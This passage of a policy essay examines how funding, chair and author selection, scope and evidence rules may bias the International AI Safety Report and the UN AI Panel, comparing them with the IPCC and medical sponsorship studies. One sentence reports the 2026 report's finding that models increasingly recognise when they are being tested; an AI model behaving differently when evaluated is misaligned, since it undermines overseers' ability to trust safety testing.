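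The contributors' page of the 2026 report lists LawZero beside Bengio's name but does not list LawZero's donors, so someone who reads only the report would not learn that some of them also support the employers of other writers. The same issue will arise with the UN Panel's first comprehensive report, due in May 2027, when Germany will be both a donor to the Panel and a main funder of its co-chair's laboratory. There is no evidence that Germany has asked for anything in return.

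### Who funded the research cited

The fourth flow takes the most work to trace, because each reference has its own funder. The UN Panel's list has 386 entries, and few readers will trace them all. A reader would do better to pick the ten or so sentences that state a report's main conclusions, open the sources behind them, and read the acknowledgements and authors' affiliations. Companies write many of the sources on AI themselves, and in those cases the affiliation is enough to identify the funder.

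The finding that AI agents can reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour appears to come from METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. METR is funded mainly by donations. It says that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A sceptic who suspects the donors of wanting alarming numbers would do better to check the tasks, because a time measurement is much easier to audit than a judgement about what the time means.

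Tracing references can also show how few people the reports rely on. The UN Panel's reference list includes a 2023 GovAI paper on the risks and benefits of making the most capable models openly available. Two of its authors, Elizabeth Seger and Richard Moulange, are among the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report. The list also includes a Stanford policy brief from the same year that is more favourable to open models, and two of its authors, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, are among the 33 as well. It is reassuring that the references on open models lead to different institutions with different funders. But the two reports share a chair, and the UN Panel also relies partly on people who write the other report.

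### What governments want

Governments' announcements show their own interests in AI. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, writes in his foreword to the 2026 report that shared understanding will "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. India's minister asks in his foreword for fair access to computing power and data. Neither minister asks for a frightening report. Canada and Germany want to depend less on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists "sovereign AI capacity" as an aim and names LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. When the money arrived in September, Canada's industry minister spoke of good jobs and her German colleague spoke of technological sovereignty.

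Some governments also nominate officials whose job is to promote AI. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists France's national coordinator for AI, who works in a ministry's directorate for enterprises, and the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure. Other governments chose people further from industrial policy, such as the Indian professor Balaraman Ravindran. The United States declined to back the 2026 report, and its government openly wants American companies to win.

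Sponsoring governments also have an interest in security. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

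Planning for the 2026 International AI Safety Report began that same month, and the finished edition dropped some subjects, including bias. The sponsor's new priorities may have influenced the decision, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the writers gave other reasons, including the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier risks. The 2026 edition also kept its chapters on labour markets and human autonomy, which a security ministry would have cut first. The sponsor's influence therefore looks possible but small.

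Public sponsors do have a stake in what a report concludes, but their interests conflict. A government that wants people to adopt AI would prefer a calm report, while one that has just founded a safety institute, or wants public support for a national alternative to American models, benefits from an alarming one. Often the same government has both interests, so it is hard to predict which way any slant will run. A sponsor whose departments want different answers is also less dangerous than one with a single aim.

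A finding that hurts the sponsor is more credible than one that helps. The 2026 report says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is awkward for a report produced with staff from an institute whose main work is testing models, though a cynic could also read it as an argument for a bigger testing budget.

### How much sponsors sway reviews

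The best evidence on sponsorship effects comes from medicine, where researchers have compared many reviews of the same question. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Assessors scored each review for quality without knowing its authors' affiliations or funding, and the researchers separately determined whether any author had ties to the tobacco industry.

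Barnes and Bero found that 29 of the 31 reviews with an industry-affiliated author (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After they controlled for the quality of the review, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion. The odds of concluding "not harmful" were about 88 times higher for reviews with an industry-affiliated author, although with so few reviews the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 to 476. The industry's reviewers were like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who is hired to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. Since nearly all of them reached the same conclusion, a reader could learn almost nothing from it about whether smoke was harmful.

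Peer review and sound methods did not protect the reader either, since neither predicted the conclusion once affiliation was taken into account. Defenders of synthesis reports often point to their procedures, and this finding is a reason to be cautious about that defense.

*Cochrane Reviews Compared with Industry Supported Meta-Analyses and Other Meta-Analyses of the Same Drugs* (Anders Jørgensen, Jørgen Hilden and Peter Gøtzsche, *BMJ*, 2006) made a tighter comparison by matching 24 other meta-analyses to Cochrane reviews that compared the same two drugs for the same disease. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and does not let drug companies pay for them. Of the 24 other meta-analyses, eight had drug company support, nine did not declare their support, and seven had non-industry support or none.

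On a quality scale from 0 to 7, Cochrane reviews had a median score of 7, and the other reviews had a median of 3. Seven of the industry-supported reviews reached a conclusion, and all seven recommended the experimental drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, even though their estimates of the drugs' effects were on average about the same as those in the industry-supported reviews.

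*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Differences in the usual measures of bias risk, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the gap. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

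The effect in these figures is strong for tobacco and moderate for medicine generally. The tobacco figure is a poor model for other fields, because that industry was defending its existence against evidence that was already strong. A typical sponsor is probably more like the ones Lundh studied.

### From companies to charities and states

Nobody seems to have done an equivalent study of AI risk reports, so the medical results can only suggest what to expect. A drug company knows which answer it wants and can estimate how much money that answer would bring in. A philanthropist who funds work on extinction risk makes no money if people believe the risk is real. The philanthropist may be just as attached to the conclusion but, unlike a drug company, could in principle be glad to learn it was wrong.

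Jørgensen and colleagues provide a little direct support for treating charities differently. They found that reviews with non-profit support or none were about as cautious in their conclusions as the Cochrane reviews. But there were only seven such reviews, and a medical charity usually does not care which of two drugs wins. The large funders of AI safety chose the field because they already believed that AI is dangerous, so they are less disinterested than the word "philanthropy" suggests.

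Companies and philanthropists also influence research differently. A company can commission a review and hope for a certain result, or shelve an unfavorable one. Philanthropists in this field mostly choose people and give them general support, so the selection happens before the work begins and a researcher need never feel any pressure. The resulting literature can be as one-sided as if someone had dictated it, even though each author can truthfully say that nobody told them what to write. Disclosure rules require authors to report payments and instructions, so they are poor at detecting influence through selection.

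The medical evidence on sponsorship effects is very little help in judging government sponsorship. Studies mostly compare companies with all other funders, including public ones, and so treat the state as a neutral baseline. That may be fair for a trial of a blood-pressure drug, but it is a poor assumption when the same ministry commissions a report, runs an institute whose budget depends on the subject, and wants investors to build data centres.

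AI risk also lacks a standard like the ones the medical studies used to judge reviews. Barnes and Bero could tell which reviews were wrong because the harm from passive smoking was already well established, and Jørgensen and colleagues could use Cochrane reviews for comparison. Nobody knows the right probability of loss of control, and no neutral body has reviewed the same literature under strict rules. If a philanthropic report and a public one reached different conclusions, that would suggest at least one was biased, but the difference alone wouldn't show which.

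The drug reviews reported much the same numbers whoever paid for them. The sponsor's influence showed in the recommendations and the missing reservations, and this is the finding that applies best to AI reports. A synthesis report on AI produces few numbers of its own and consists mostly of interpretation of other people's results. A reader who suspects a sponsor's influence should therefore compare each conclusion with the finding it rests on and check whether the original study's caveats were kept.

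## Choosing the chair and the authors

Whether a summary keeps a study's caveats depends on who drafts it. Defenders of publicly funded reports therefore rely on required breadth, a rule that a report's authors or advisers must come from many countries, disciplines, sectors or points of view. They hope a mixed group will bring arguments that a small circle of grantees would never hear. Whether it does depends on which kind of breadth the rule requires.

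### Four kinds of breadth

Choosing authors from many countries brings in people who know how AI works, or fails to work, far from where it is built. Choosing them from many disciplines brings in other methods. An economist, for example, will ask how long earlier technologies took to change wages. Choosing them from different sectors brings in people who have seen AI systems from inside a company, a regulator or a charity. Breadth of opinion means including people who would answer the report's main question differently.

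Only breadth of opinion supplies a missing counter-argument directly. Other kinds of breadth may supply one if people from a certain country or profession happen to hold the neglected view, though they may not. For example, the UN Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, differ in country, discipline and sector, but both have publicly warned about the danger AI poses to the human species.

### How the AI Safety Report gets its writers

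The chair of the International AI Safety Report chooses its writers, while governments nominate its Expert Advisory Panel. Under the procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", as well as the senior advisers. He has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The secretariat handles the recruiting and advises him on whom to pick, so staff of the British institute that hosts the secretariat have some influence on the choice. The document does not provide for an open call for writers or limit the chair's term.

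Britain commissioned Bengio as chair, also without an election. In early 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that he would stay on for that year and that Britain would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home.

These procedures do include the principle that the process should be "inclusive of experts across a breadth of views", and should seek a diversity of backgrounds "where relevant". So on paper, opinion comes before nationality. But the chair alone decides whether he has met the principle, and he doesn't have to explain his choices. The British government wrote the procedures for the first report and meant to review them before the next. It was still pointing readers to them in July 2025, when work on the 2026 edition was under way.

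The advisory panel represents a wide range of countries, but many of its members are officials. The British government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* has 33 places, 31 of them filled. At least 17 of the 31 nominees worked for a government or an intergovernmental body, and only four are listed as university academics. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. Britain nominated the chief scientific adviser of the department that commissioned the report. According to the list, panel members also "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", which could make it harder for them to object to those findings as reviewers.

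The United States still had a nominee in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not include her in its author list, although about a third of its 33 writers work at American institutions. The report therefore lost a government reviewer when the United States withdrew, but few, if any, American writers.

The writers work in far fewer countries than the panel represents. Of the employers that Bengio and colleagues list for them, only Concordia AI, in Beijing, is outside Europe and North America. The list doesn't give nationalities, and some of the writers surely come from other regions. But the report's claim to represent 30 countries rests mostly on people who comment on drafts.

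### The UN Panel's rules

The UN General Assembly took much more care over geography. Its resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to choose candidates based on their expertise, "an interdisciplinary perspective", and geographical and gender balance. He also had to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. Besides the cap of two members per nationality or affiliation, the resolution bars UN employees and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

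The resolution sets no requirement about members' opinions, so it would have allowed the Secretary-General to propose 40 people who all thought loss of control likely, or who all thought it absurd. When the Assembly debated the appointments, however, Britain said that the Panel's legitimacy depended on its ability to "reflect diverse perspectives", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China asked for a focus on capacity-building, and Iran asked that developing countries be heard.

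The nationality rules produced a panel of 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries, but the UN's *Panel Members* page lists several of them at universities in North America and Europe. The Senegalese member teaches at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zurich and the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon. The Nigerian is at Dalhousie University in Canada, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis is at Washington University in St. Louis. They may well know things about their home countries that their colleagues miss, but they work in the same academic world as those colleagues.

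The Panel's members come from a wide range of disciplines. They include a philosopher of technology, a physicist who studies space radiation, a physician, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an expert on children's rights online. They also come from a range of sectors, though no rule requires this, and some work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank.

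The duty to disclose conflicts of interest starts at nomination and continues throughout a member's term. The resolution calls on donors to make their contributions public, but it does not call for members' disclosures to be published. It also does not list interests that disqualify a candidate, and Ukraine's complaint about the Russian expert shows the difficulty this creates. His job at Sberbank and his chairmanship of Russia's national AI ethics commission are on the UN's website, so the dispute was about whether they should have ruled him out.

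### How the IPCC selects authors

The IPCC's rules are the most explicit about authors' opinions. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, governments and observer organisations, which include universities and non-profits, nominate experts. The Bureau of each working group, a committee of scientists elected by member governments, then selects authors from those lists and may add others known for their publications. Each author team "shall aim to reflect" the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise; geography, normally with two or more authors from developing countries; a mix of people with and without previous IPCC experience; and gender balance. Teams may also include people from industry and non-profit organisations, according to the IPCC (2021), but no rule requires them.

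The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) show how this worked for Working Group III, which covers climate change mitigation. It received 1,211 nominations by 17 April 2025. Its staff sorted the nominees by expertise, using keywords that the Bureau had agreed in advance. Each Bureau member then spent up to six weeks ranking the nominees independently, aiming to find six people for each chapter. After two online meetings, the members finished the teams over three days in Geneva, choosing 222 people for 15 chapters.

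The procedures require the Bureau to tell governments how far it met its aims. Its report gives the shares of authors who are from developing countries and countries in economic transition (about half), women (about two in five) and newcomers (about three in five), along with the previous cycle's figures. It gives no figure for the range of views, although that is the first aim on the list. The IPCC's (2025) totals for all three working groups also lack one. They cover 664 experts from 111 countries, chosen from 3,771 nominees. Of those experts, 51% are from developing or transition countries and 46% are women. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south*, an outside count, also sorts the authors by country and gender.

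This gap is understandable, since people's nationalities are officially recorded and their opinions are not. But a committee will naturally work hardest on the results it has to publish. If the Bureau met its targets for women and newcomers but picked 222 people who all held the same view, its statistics would still show a success.

The IPCC's advantage over the AI Safety Report is that several Bureau members have to agree on an author and answer to governments for the result, so no one person's acquaintances fill the list. Experts can also get in through observer organisations, without their government's help. This may be one reason 55 of the new authors are from the United States, second only to Britain's 59, even though the American contract for part of Working Group III's support staff ended in February 2025.

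| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | An elected Bureau |
| Country | Advisory panel only | Balance required, at most two members per nationality | An aim for each author team |
| Discipline | "Range of backgrounds" | "Interdisciplinary perspective" | An aim for each author team |
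| Sector | No rule | At most two members per employer, no UN staff | Industry and non-profits allowed |
| Opinion | A general principle | No rule | An aim for each author team, which the IPCC does not count |

### What range of opinion the 2026 report has

The rules are weak, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes people who disagree about AI risk. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton is one of its writers, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan is one of its 24 senior advisers. They wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser, is a Nobel Prize-winning economist who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. The senior advisers also include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Stuart Russell, who has long argued that people could lose control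 of machines that pursue fixed objectives.

Kapoor's part in the 2025 edition is the best evidence that a broad choice of authors can bring in a missing argument. According to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), he led the edition's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that readers should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. In 2023, for example, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, but Kapoor pointed out that all of the information was also on Wikipedia. Because he drafted the argument himself, the main text presented it in the words of someone who believed it.

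Kapoor also told Ali that the debate had shifted from evidence towards "speculation and existential risks", and praised the report for finding agreement among experts with "wildly different opinions". Praise from a sceptic is some evidence in the report's favour, although he helped to write it. His example concerns the misuse of open models, where there are tests to argue about, so it doesn't show that the sceptical case on loss of control had an equally good advocate.

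The senior advisers' views also vary less than the famous names suggest. Four of the 24 (Hinton, Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University) had already written a paper with Bengio. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI. So these four had publicly taken the chair's side on the most disputed question before the 2026 report began. Narayanan is the only adviser about equally well known for arguing the other side, since Acemoglu's doubts are mainly about economics. Senior advisers also give direction and comments but do not normally draft, and Kapoor is not one of the nine people in the senior writing roles.

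Which sections the dissenters write matters as much as how many dissenters there are. Suppose that one expert in twenty could make a strong case against a report's main conclusion, and that the chair picked writers at random. A team of 33 would have a 1 − 0.95^33, or about 82%, chance of including at least one such person. But if three people draft a given section, the chance that it has one is only about 14%. Chairs do not pick at random. A chair who looks for dissenters can easily beat these odds, while one who recruits from his own circle will do worse.

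### Who is missing

In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not. Neither LeCun nor Mitchell is among the 2026 report's writers, senior advisers or named reviewers.

LeCun's absence is more striking because he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Hinton, who both worked on the report. Of the three, he is the one who thinks the danger is overblown. He argues that today's language models lack the understanding and planning needed for human-level intelligence, and that engineers can design later systems to stay within limits. Meta reviewed a draft, but a company's comments do not replace those of a scientist who wants to win the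 argument.

Bengio may have invited both of them, since the report lists only people who accepted. Critics of a project often refuse to be associated with it. If they declined, the chair is not at fault, but the effect on the reader is the same. A report could help by listing the people who declined and the people who presented their arguments instead.

The contributors also include nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders are at the opposite extreme and think that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The chair's own position is therefore not at the edge of the debate, and a defender could say that he left out the extremes on both sides. That would be reasonable if the middle of the field were in the right place, but Trammell's filter gives a reason to doubt this. People who found the early arguments weak mostly left the field, so a panel drawn from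 the middle of those who remain will lean the way they do.

### A chair with strong views

A chair who has taken a public position has some advantages. He knows the arguments well, and readers who know his opinion can allow for it. Bengio is also the most-cited computer scientist in the world, according to the UN, and few others could have persuaded over 100 experts to contribute. It would be hard to find someone who knows as much and has no opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

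But under the 2024 procedures the chair alone controls the scope, the choice of authors and the wording. His errors of judgement can affect all three, and nobody has equal power to correct them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that the writers share discretion and that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views. They do not explain what happens when the team and the chair disagree.

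The chair's decision to invite Kapoor and Narayanan counts in his favour, because someone who wanted a one-sided report would have had no reason to invite them. Still, readers have to rely on his fairness, and a rule could make them less dependent on it. The General Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The organisers of a report on AI risk could similarly require co-chairs who disagree about the main risk, and make them both sign the text. This would slow the drafting, and two stubborn chairs might agree only on vague sentences. But readers would have good reason to trust any precise sentence that both chairs accepted.

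### The same people on both bodies

Besides Bengio, three members of the UN Panel worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the advisory panel. Schölkopf was also a senior adviser in 2025, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

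The overlap extends to the administration. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, was the UN's nominee on the AI Safety Report's advisory panel. He also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, according to the United Nations, though the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work.

Four members out of 40 is a small overlap. It can be useful, because people who know both projects can prevent needless duplication, and Brazil or India might have few other experts with the time and standing to serve. It becomes a problem if officials treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Suppose a reader thinks a finding equally likely to be true or false, and each report is right 80% of the time. If both reports support the finding and their errors are independent, the odds are 16 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 94%. If the second report merely repeats the first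 one's judgement, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%. The true figure for these two bodies must lie somewhere between, and is probably nearer 80% on loss of control, the subject on which their shared chair is most active.

### Three public panels with different membership rules

Governments have chosen experts in quite different ways. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, needed a committee to settle whether smoking was harmful. The Public Health Service, which sponsored the committee, had already named smoking as the principal cause of rising lung cancer. Terry gave a list of 150 scientists to medical associations, federal agencies and the tobacco industry's institute, and let each organization strike out names without giving a reason. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, candidates qualified only if they had taken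 no previous stand on tobacco use.

Five of the ten men on the committee smoked, according to Time's *Smoking*. In May 1963, when officials suddenly shortened the committee's timetable, the members threatened to resign together and go to the press. With the help of more than 150 consultants, they reviewed over 7,000 articles and reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The verdict was more damaging because the industry had helped choose the committee and could hardly call it biased.

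Donald Shopland, who worked on the committee's staff, told the Cancer History Project that the rule "pretty much eliminated anybody" who had done research on smoking and health. The members therefore had to learn the subject from scratch. They managed because they had thousands of studies to read and consultants who knew the field.

The same rule would be harder to apply to AI. It would exclude Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Narayanan and LeCun, and most others who have written about loss of control. The remaining scientists would find fewer decisive studies and would have to judge long chains of argument, where a newcomer may be persuaded by whoever explains best. But newcomers have an advantage over specialists, because they have not been through Trammell's filter. It would be instructive to try a panel of ten able outsiders, with advocates from both sides as consultants, and a government could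 do this for much less than the cost of an institute.

France, by contrast, put interested parties on its AI commission, which reported in March 2024. The members included LeCun of Meta; Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral; and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who is now on the UN Panel. The government wanted to know how France could profit from AI. The commission recommended large public investment and played down the catastrophic scenarios that worried the British. One member, the French computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux, was later a senior adviser to Bengio's report.

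Public money paid for both reports, but a reader who saw only the French one would be calmer about AI risk than a reader who saw only Bengio's. The difference comes partly from the question each government asked, but each report's membership also suits its conclusions. Mistral's chief executive, who helped write the French report, was unlikely to urge caution with his own company's products.

The US Energy Department's 2025 climate report is the clearest case of a government picking people for their conclusions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, who all think mainstream climate science overstates the danger of warming. The department published their *Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* in July.

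The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In August 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Department of Energy, arguing that it had set up a one-sided committee in secret. The department dissolved the committee within weeks, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the Act.

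The five authors did some good by putting a minority case into print in its strongest form. More than 85 climate scientists then published a detailed reply, so readers could compare the two. A one-sided literature needs someone to commission the missing rebuttals, and this came close. The department went wrong by presenting one side's case as its own review of the science. If it had published the same text as a commissioned objection, next to an answer, it would have done something that the IPCC does not do.

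The Act comes closer to making breadth of opinion enforceable than the rules of any of the three international bodies. But it does not define which points of view count or what a fair balance between them is, and American courts have disagreed about whether judges can decide these questions. No comparable statute binds the UN Panel or the International AI Safety Report.

### What happens when the panel changes

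Medical researchers have tested whether a panel's membership changes its verdict. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two panels that judged when spinal manipulation is a suitable treatment for low-back pain. One consisted only of chiropractors, who perform the treatment for a living, and the other mixed chiropractors with doctors from other specialties. The all-chiropractor panel judged the treatment suitable for more kinds of patient.

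Hutchings and Raine (2006) later reviewed research on formal consensus methods in health care and also found that clinicians who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than colleagues who do not. These studies support the idea that membership matters, since panels with different members gave different answers to the same questions, but they do not show which panel was right. The chiropractors may have been protecting their income, or they may have known from experience which patients benefit.

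A panel made up mostly of AI safety researchers will probably rate the danger of AI, and the need for more safety research, higher than a mixed panel would. A panel of developers will probably rate both lower, as the French commission's report suggests. Choosing members from different disciplines and sectors can therefore help, but mainly when their livelihoods or training lead them to different answers. A linguist from Colorado and a computer scientist from Uganda make a panel on AI broader, but they may not add any disagreement about loss of control.

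### Choosing for opinion

A panel that mirrors the views of people who publish on AI risk inherits any lean in that literature. A panel that gives each side the same number of seats risks false balance, as climate panels would if they split their seats evenly between the IPCC's authors and Wright's five authors. Allocating seats by number is probably the wrong approach, because a panel needs its members' arguments rather than their votes. One capable believer in each serious position would provide enough breadth of opinion, provided that this person helps to draft the relevant section and can make sure the case against the main conclusion is put properly.

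Rishi Bommasani, another of the 2026 report's writers, would open up the process instead. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argues that Bengio's report is the best available synthesis of the evidence but does not form consensus, and that no institution does so for AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take this on because scientists can easily join it. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. An open process would make it harder for a chair to leave someone out, even by accident.

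But conference attendees are a selected group too. Most people who attend NeurIPS have chosen to build AI, and Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on the industry's money. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Those rules could deal with a researcher who owns shares in an AI company, but not with a conference full of people who would have chosen another career if they thought their work was likely to end in disaster.

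## Setting the question and deciding what evidence counts

A well-chosen panel still has to answer the question its sponsor sets, using the sources its rules allow. Organisers usually settle the question and the rules before anyone drafts a chapter. Either can favour one side of a dispute, even when the organisers are trying to be fair.

### A report about risks

The UK government's February 2024 objectives for the International AI Safety Report call for syntheses of the scientific literature on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In its press release about the guiding principles, the government promised a "balanced assessment of the risks of AI". Writers can weigh every argument about a danger fairly and still leave out what people would lose by avoiding it.

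The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, is open about its focus on risks. The 2025 edition calls the benefits of general-purpose AI vast, places them outside its scope, and reminds policymakers to consider both benefits and risks. It also leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of development and adoption. An official deciding whether to slow AI down could therefore learn from it what might go wrong without new rules, but not what would be lost by adopting them. The 2026 edition goes a little further, warning in its section on loss of control that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce AI's benefits.

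Leaving out benefits doesn't necessarily distort the estimate of a risk, since a report about risks could still conclude that one of them is negligible. But the report's structure makes that conclusion awkward to write. In the 2026 edition, sections on particular risks end with mitigations and challenges for policymakers, so a writer who thought a risk was imaginary would have to say so under headings meant for risks that need managing.

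Bengio explains that the interim report covered only general-purpose AI because the writers had little time, progress in this kind of AI was fastest, and its risks were less well understood. This left out most of the harm from narrow AI (AI that does one task or a few similar ones), such as biased hiring decisions and car crashes.

### Narrowing to emerging risks

Bengio and colleagues also cite what they call the "evidence dilemma" to justify dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition. Policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues chose emerging risks because this dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited.

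That is a good reason to study these risks, but it also means choosing subjects partly because they have little evidence. The 2025 edition listed harms that were already well established: scams, sexual images that show children or were made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable outputs, and privacy violations. The 2026 edition dropped two of these five but kept loss of control, which the 2025 edition called hypothetical.

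The interim report had six sections on systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI. They covered jobs, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has two, on jobs and human autonomy.

This changed the report's proportions only slightly. Loss of control takes up about 8 of the 51 pages on risks in the 2026 edition (16%), compared with about 3 of 22 in the interim report (14%). The other remaining subjects also got more room. The main loss is that readers can no longer compare uncertain dangers with some of the best-documented ones. A minister with a limited budget can't use the 2026 edition to decide whether biased AI systems deserve attention before uncontrollable ones.

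### The UN Panel's wider question

Because the UN Panel must cover opportunities as well as risks, its preliminary report includes much that the 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves out, such as the environment, languages that AI handles badly, and uses in farming and medicine. Because it covers so much, it goes into less depth. Its findings on seven domains fill about 18 pages, and loss of control has no section of its own.

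A mandate to cover both opportunities and risks also encourages writers to pair them. The Panel's members write, for example, that AI companions offer meaningful benefits but create significant risks of dependency and harm. Both claims may be true, but readers don't learn whether the benefits or the risks are larger, or for whom. If the evidence for one claim is much stronger, pairing them creates a small false balance.

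The United Nations preliminary report excludes autonomous weapons and military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies because the Panel's mandate is non-military. In the interim report, Bengio likewise left autonomous weapons to other forums. Neither government-sponsored body examines what armed forces do with AI. The omission is defensible because other institutions discuss the subject, but it also suits most of the sponsors.

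### The glyphosate case

In 2015 two public bodies reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

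IARC and EFSA had asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and does not estimate how likely it is to do so at the levels people normally encounter. Later that year it put red meat in the same category as glyphosate. IARC also considered the products farmers spray, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA was advising regulators on whether to renew approval of the active ingredient, so it assessed glyphosate alone. It also set a daily intake it considered safe.

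They had also admitted different studies. IARC uses only publicly available research, so it relied more heavily on journals, which prefer to publish studies that find an effect. EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had to submit to regulators. Outsiders could not fully check those studies, and the manufacturers had a product to sell. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently, so their rules on evidence explain much of the disagreement but not all of it.

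In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet. This conclusion and an earlier one issued under the World Health Organization's name answered different questions, so a reader who knew both questions could accept both conclusions, even though they sounded contradictory.

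The same confusion is possible with loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, be inclined to use them harmfully, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. A panel that asked whether AI could ever escape control, as IARC might, would concentrate on future capabilities. A panel that asked how likely this was under realistic safeguards would need evidence on all three conditions, and might sound much calmer. The 2026 team discusses all three but doesn't estimate an overall probability, so a hurried reader could mistake its account of a possible danger for a forecast.

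### What the interim report counted as a good source

The interim report's writers could not require peer review, so Bengio committed them to citing only high-quality sources and listed six marks of quality. Each mark could help or hurt a well-funded literature.

1. *The source makes an original contribution that advances the field.* This can count against a rebuttal, since a paper that shows why somebody else's argument fails may add no new theory or data.
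2. *It engages comprehensively with existing work and interprets it accurately.* People with salaries have more time to read everything. But the mark also penalises a funded author who ignores critics.
3. *It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.* This works directly against one-sided writing.
4. *It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically.* Experiments pass this test more easily than arguments do, and experiments on AI cost money.
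5. *It highlights the limitations of its methods.* This works against overconfident papers on either side.
6. *It has been influential in the scientific community.* This favours whichever side has more people writing.

The sixth mark can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 people write about loss of control, 80 who think it likely and 20 who do not. Each has a 25% chance of citing a good paper from their own side and a 5% chance of citing an equally good one from the other side. A paper from the larger side would get 21 citations on average, and a paper from the smaller side only 9. If the report's writers treated ten citations as a sign of influence, they would include the first paper and exclude the second, although the two are equally good. If people cited both sides at the same rate, the difference would disappear.

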